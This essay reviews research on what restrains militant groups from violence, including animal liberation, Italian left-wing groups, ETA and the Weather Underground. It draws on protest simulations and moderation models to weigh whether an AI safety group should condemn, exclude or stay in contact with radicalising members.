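A public break can restrain some radicals and isolate others. Suppose 20 people are considering violence and each has a 1% chance of attacking somebody, for an average of 0.2 attacks. The break persuades 15 of them to give up. If the other five become six times as likely to attack, the average rises to 0.3, even though the group is three-quarters smaller. With these invented figures, the break lowers the average only if the remaining five become less than four times as likely to attack.

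### What holds violent groups back

Most militant groups commit less violence than they could. In *The internal brakes on violent escalation*, Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2019) examined how members themselves limit it. They studied jihadists in Britain and abroad, the British extreme right of the 1990s, and British animal liberation activists from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. They identified five types of brake, divided into 20 subtypes.

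| Kind of brake | The thought that holds people back | How contact or distance matters |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | "Violence won't work, and we'll lose support" | Ties to useful allies who oppose violence give radicals something to lose |
| Moral | "This is wrong", or "These people aren't fair targets" | The belief can survive without contact |
| Self-image | "We aren't that sort of group" | Respect and sanctions need contact, while disowning a more violent faction needs distance |
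| View of outsiders | "Not everyone over there is an enemy" | Friends outside the radical wing help to keep this view alive |
| Organisational | "We aren't equipped for this, and it isn't how we work" | Shared magazines, meetings and forums let radicals hear objections |

Four of the 20 brakes clearly need continued contact: useful alliances, respect and sanctions within the group, outside friendships, and shared places to argue. Only one, disowning a more violent faction, works through distance. It partly restrains the people who do it, because they then have to live up to what they said. Busher and colleagues described the brakes but didn't measure how well they work, so the count doesn't show that contact matters more than distance.

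Withholding support may have restrained radicals in the animal liberation movement. After activists set fire to a pub and endangered uninvolved people, the Animal Liberation Front's supporters' group withheld the money it usually gave to activists facing trial. No similar attack followed. The sanction mattered because activists normally expected the money. The Forum has never helped Halt and so has no help to withdraw. Its disapproval may therefore matter less to Halt than a rebuke from the people who pay Halt's lawyers.

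Moderates in the same movement also weakened some of the restraints on radicals by keeping their distance. Radicals had a reason to hold back because they saw the larger animal welfare organisations as possible sources of money and practical help. That reason weakened when some of those organisations distanced themselves. By contrast, the magazine *Arkangel*, which some of the more radical activists had founded to unite the movement, gave moderates a place to criticise violent tactics in front of the people using them.

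A follow-up paper, *How the “Internal Brakes” on Violent Escalation Work and Fail* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2021), notes that much of the criticism came just after an attack. After explosive devices went off in Bristol in 1989 and 1990, activists wrote to the movement's magazines in disgust. Nobody used that type of device again, although radicals went on using incendiary ones. Extreme-right groups likewise disowned David Copeland after he planted nail bombs in London in 1999, and nobody repeated his attacks.

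The Copeland case is weak evidence, because police arrested him within hours of his third bomb and very few people plant nail bombs in any year. The Bristol case is somewhat stronger evidence. Activists who were still willing to start fires avoided explosives, as one would expect if the letters had helped set a limit. But the police hunt for the bombers could have had the same effect.

Exclusion had worse results for the British National Party, which had created a group called Combat 18 to protect its events, then banned it while trying to win elections. According to Busher and colleagues, Combat 18 became more violent as the party's modernisers lost influence over it. Much of that violence was against rivals inside the movement, and the group fell apart after one of its feuds ended in murder. The ban may have helped the party's image, but it also ended whatever control the party still had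 over the group.

Busher and colleagues also suggest that some people want to back out of violence but are afraid of looking weak. Late in a British campaign against an animal-testing company, talk of winning public support let frightened activists switch to milder tactics and call the change strategic. When moderates condemn a plan, their wording can leave such people a way back ("Arson is wrong, and anyone who gives up this plan can still work with us") or deny them one ("These people were never part of our movement").

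The reasons a group gives for rejecting violence matter too. Leaders often hold back violence by arguing that the conditions for it haven't been met. This avoids a quarrel over principle, but the restraint ends once somebody argues that the conditions have changed. Members of Al-Muhajiroun, a British jihadist group, dropped their limits after Islamic State declared a caliphate. An AI safety group that condemns arson only because it would backfire has the same problem. Someone who believes that everything else has failed and extinction is near will think the objection no longer applies, unless he has also heard that burning people's workplaces is wrong.

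### Splits in Italy and Spain

Donatella della Porta has studied how left-wing, right-wing, nationalist and religious groups went underground. In *Competitive escalation during protest cycles*, a draft chapter for her 2013 book *Clandestine Political Violence*, she reports that Italy's left-wing underground groups developed inside larger, nonviolent organisations and then broke away from them.

Prima Linea, the second-largest such group in Italy, emerged from a split in a communist organisation at the end of 1976, when some members were facing prosecution for the organisation's first assassination. One wing condemned illegal action, and the armed wing left. The Fighting Communist Formations split off in 1977, after radicals killed a policeman during a march in Milan. The majority wanted to keep legal structures and mass protest, and the minority went underground.

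In both cases the first killing came before the split, so the moderates can't have caused it by leaving. This weakens the support these cases seem to give the isolation account. If the moderates had stayed, they might have prevented later deaths, or they might have ended up sheltering killers.

The Basque separatist group ETA is a better example of an expulsion that backfired. In 1959, the Basque Nationalist Party expelled one member of a discontented youth group, and hundreds of others quit to follow him and founded ETA. But ETA's first acknowledged killing came in 1968, after nine more years of Franco's dictatorship, so the expulsion explains the group's founding much better than its killings.

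Della Porta also describes a process that doesn't require expulsion. As a wave of protest declines, moderates tend to leave first. Suppose ten of a group's 100 members favour violence. If 60 moderates and two radicals leave, the eight remaining radicals make up 21% of the group, even though nobody has changed their mind. They also have fewer moderates to argue with. The remaining organisations compete for a shrinking number of activists, some by becoming more extreme.

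The competition was only one cause. Italian left-wing activists fought neo-fascists in the streets, sometimes daily, and also fought the police. Della Porta (2014) argues in the lecture *On Violence and Repression* that repression often escalates violence instead of controlling it. AI protesters face nothing comparable, so a split among them would happen in much calmer conditions.

### Students for a Democratic Society

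The moderates didn't expel the radicals who formed the Weather Underground, although the group looks like the standard example of radicals turning violent after a split. The radicals took over the organisation they shared with the moderates and closed it.

Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) was the largest radical student organisation in the United States and a leading opponent of the Vietnam War. Mark Rudd, its last national secretary, recalls in *SDS & Weather* that it had over 100,000 members on almost 400 campuses. Other estimates are nearer 30,000. His faction, Weatherman, had perhaps 500 followers at its height, and most SDS members did not follow it into violence.

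At the convention in June 1969, Rudd's side was competing with Progressive Labor, a Maoist party that had been recruiting inside SDS. Rudd's side walked out, met separately and declared Progressive Labor expelled. Progressive Labor's supporters replied that a minority had walked out because it was losing, according to a report from the time in the Encyclopedia of Anti-Revisionism On-Line. Both sides claimed to be the real SDS, but Weatherman's leaders got the national office.

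They then tested whether militancy would attract people. According to *fall 1969 spring 1970*, a history of SDS, Rudd predicted on television that thousands of young people would come to Chicago that October to fight the police, but only a few hundred came. The leaders could have concluded that street fighting had no mass support and gone back to organising students, but by January 1970 they had shut down SDS. Spector (2013) recalls in *SDS, the 1960s, and Education for Revolution* that Weatherman destroyed the membership list while hundreds of activists tried to keep SDS going.

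On 6 March 1970, three members of Weatherman died in a New York townhouse when a nail bomb they were making to attack a dance at an army base exploded. The survivors went underground and kept bombing buildings, but they usually gave warnings, and these bombings killed nobody. In December, the leaders published a statement that criticised the plans behind the townhouse bomb as a military error. Moderates had been criticising the group for months without much effect, so the deaths of their friends seem to have been what restrained the survivors.

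The case supports half of the isolation account. Weatherman grew more violent as it lost contact with a broad membership, but it had cut itself off. Other causes of the violence are at least as plausible, including the war and the Chicago police's killing of the Black Panther leader Fred Hampton in December 1969. Keeping Rudd's faction out of the national office might not have stopped it from building bombs, but it might have let thousands of peaceful students keep their organisation. Rudd came to see the closure as a disaster, and his biographical note at Waging Nonviolence attributes it to "delusions about revolution".

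### Do peaceful groups keep desperate people from acting alone?

After the attack on Sam Altman's home, PauseAI argued that without organised, peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". This argument fits the restraints on violence that depend on contact with other people. A frightened person who joins a campaign gets something useful to do and meets people who will notice if he starts talking about guns.

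The events of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence either way. The man arrested after the attack had averaged fewer than two messages a month on PauseAI's server, so he was barely part of its community. Sam Kirchner's colleagues at Stop AI knew him well. They could not stop him from assaulting one of them, but they were in a position to warn others. Close contact may therefore help more with detecting danger than with preventing it.

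PauseAI may help create the desperation it hopes to channel, because it tells people that AI may kill them, but companies and commentators frighten people too. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported a concern that presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. A peaceful group at least offers them the belief that they can change what happens.

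That belief may be hard to maintain if protest keeps failing. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (Thomas, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer simulation of repeated failure, based on nine earlier experiments. In those experiments, 1,663 people imagined taking lawful or radical action for causes such as the environment or marriage equality, then learned that their movement had succeeded or failed. Failure made people more likely to stop identifying with the movement, especially if they had imagined acting radically. It also made them more likely to endorse radical tactics.

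The simulation follows 1,000 protesters through 10,000 rounds. All start out active and using conventional tactics. In each round, an authority announces that the protest has succeeded or failed. After a failure, a protester may decide that the protest achieved something anyway, or enough of his contacts may convince him that it did. He then decides whether to continue and which tactics to use.

When the authority announced failure 80% of the time and protesters found it hard to see any progress, 79% ended up inactive but inclined to radical tactics, and 14% kept protesting conventionally. When the authority announced failure only 20% of the time and protesters could easily see progress, nearly all the inactive people still preferred conventional tactics. Consistently radical activists made up at most 4% in the settings Thomas and colleagues mapped in detail.

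This gives PauseAI's argument some support, because contact with hopeful people helped keep the simulated protesters from becoming inactive radicals. In one comparison, the authority announced failure 85% of the time. Few protesters became inactive radicals if a fifth of their contacts was enough to persuade them that a protest had worked, but many did if it took four-fifths. Cutting someone off may remove the contacts who would have persuaded him. Such persuasion has to be honest, though, because a group that calls every defeat a victory will eventually lose people's trust.

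But nobody in the simulation disavows or expels anyone, so it can't show the effects of doing either. "Radical" also covers everything from peaceful civil disobedience to sabotage. Even 4% of 1,000 people is 40, and one person can set fire to a house.

### When more persuasion leaves fewer moderates

Moderates might try to win radicals over instead of shutting them out. *Encouraging moderation* (Marvel, Hong and colleagues, 2012) describes a mathematical model in which trying to win radicals over can make the moderates disappear.

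People in the model belong to one of two opposed camps or to the moderate middle. Let *A* be the share of ordinary supporters of a new doctrine, *B* the share who hold the old one, and *M* the share of moderates. A further share, *z*, are zealots for the new doctrine who never change their minds. When a believer talks to someone from the other camp, the listener becomes a moderate. When a believer talks to a moderate, the moderate joins the believer's camp. Moderates convert ordinary believers at a rate *r*. The shares then change as follows:

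change in *A* = (*z* + *A*)*M* − *AB* − *rAM*

change in *B* = *BM* − (*z* + *A*)*B* − *rBM*

The first term in each line counts moderates joining that camp, the second counts people the other camp has talked out of it, and the third counts people the moderates have won over. The table shows the equations' results if 10% of people are zealots and everyone else starts with the old doctrine.

| How hard moderates press (*r*) | Final share of moderates |
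|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 70% |
| 2 | 80% |

A little persuasion helps, but once *r* passes about 0.38 the moderates vanish. They draw ordinary believers out of both camps but can't convert the zealots. As the old camp shrinks, the zealots face less competition for people in the middle and win all of them. The moderates survive again only if they persuade much more forcefully, with *r* above about 1.1, and keep doing so. Making moderates more stubborn can also destroy them, for a similar reason. Only one of the seven strategies that Marvel and colleagues tried enlarged the middle without risking its extinction. That strategy was to change believers' minds by something other than conversation with moderates, such as a media campaign.

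The model by Marvel and colleagues proves very little about AI safety groups. They present no evidence that real people change their minds the way the model describes. Its moderates stand between two opposed doctrines, whereas a moderate AI safety group may share radicals' fears and reject only their methods. The model contains no violence or expulsions, and it assumes that zealots can't be persuaded. It does refute the idea that more persuasion must produce more moderates.

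### Condemning, excluding and staying in touch

The Forum can condemn an act, exclude the person responsible and still let someone keep talking to him. These are separate decisions, and the evidence for each is different.

The best evidence that condemning an act restrains radicals is the animal liberation movement's response to the Bristol bombs, though this is only before-and-after evidence about a rare kind of attack. Still, condemning violence doesn't require the Forum to cut any ties, so it leaves in place the brakes that depend on contact. There is no comparable evidence that condemning a peaceful blockade restrains anyone, because this research concerns violence.

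The British National Party and the Basque Nationalist Party both lost influence over the people they shut out. The Haganah had more success against the Irgun for a time, but it used kidnapping, and we can learn almost nothing from that about expelling a member. The stronger case for exclusion is that it protects other people. Somebody who has threatened violence should not have the Forum's money, its members' addresses or a key to its office, even if losing them makes him angrier. For harsh speech, removing the person as spokesperson is usually enough, without banning him from every meeting.

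No study has tested the combination of keeping private contact with radicals and warning those at risk in a protest movement. The nearest support comes from programmes against gang violence in American cities. Busher and colleagues cite these programmes because they give people a way to refuse violence without losing face. But trained workers run them, and gang members differ from activists in many ways.

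A warning can also end the contact that made it possible, since a man who learns that his friend called the police may never speak to her again. The Forum can lessen this problem by choosing one person he trusts and having her tell him at the start what she will keep private. She might promise not to repeat his doubts about the movement, but tell him that she will call the police and the people in danger if he talks about hurting someone. If he does, she should call them before she tries to repair the friendship.
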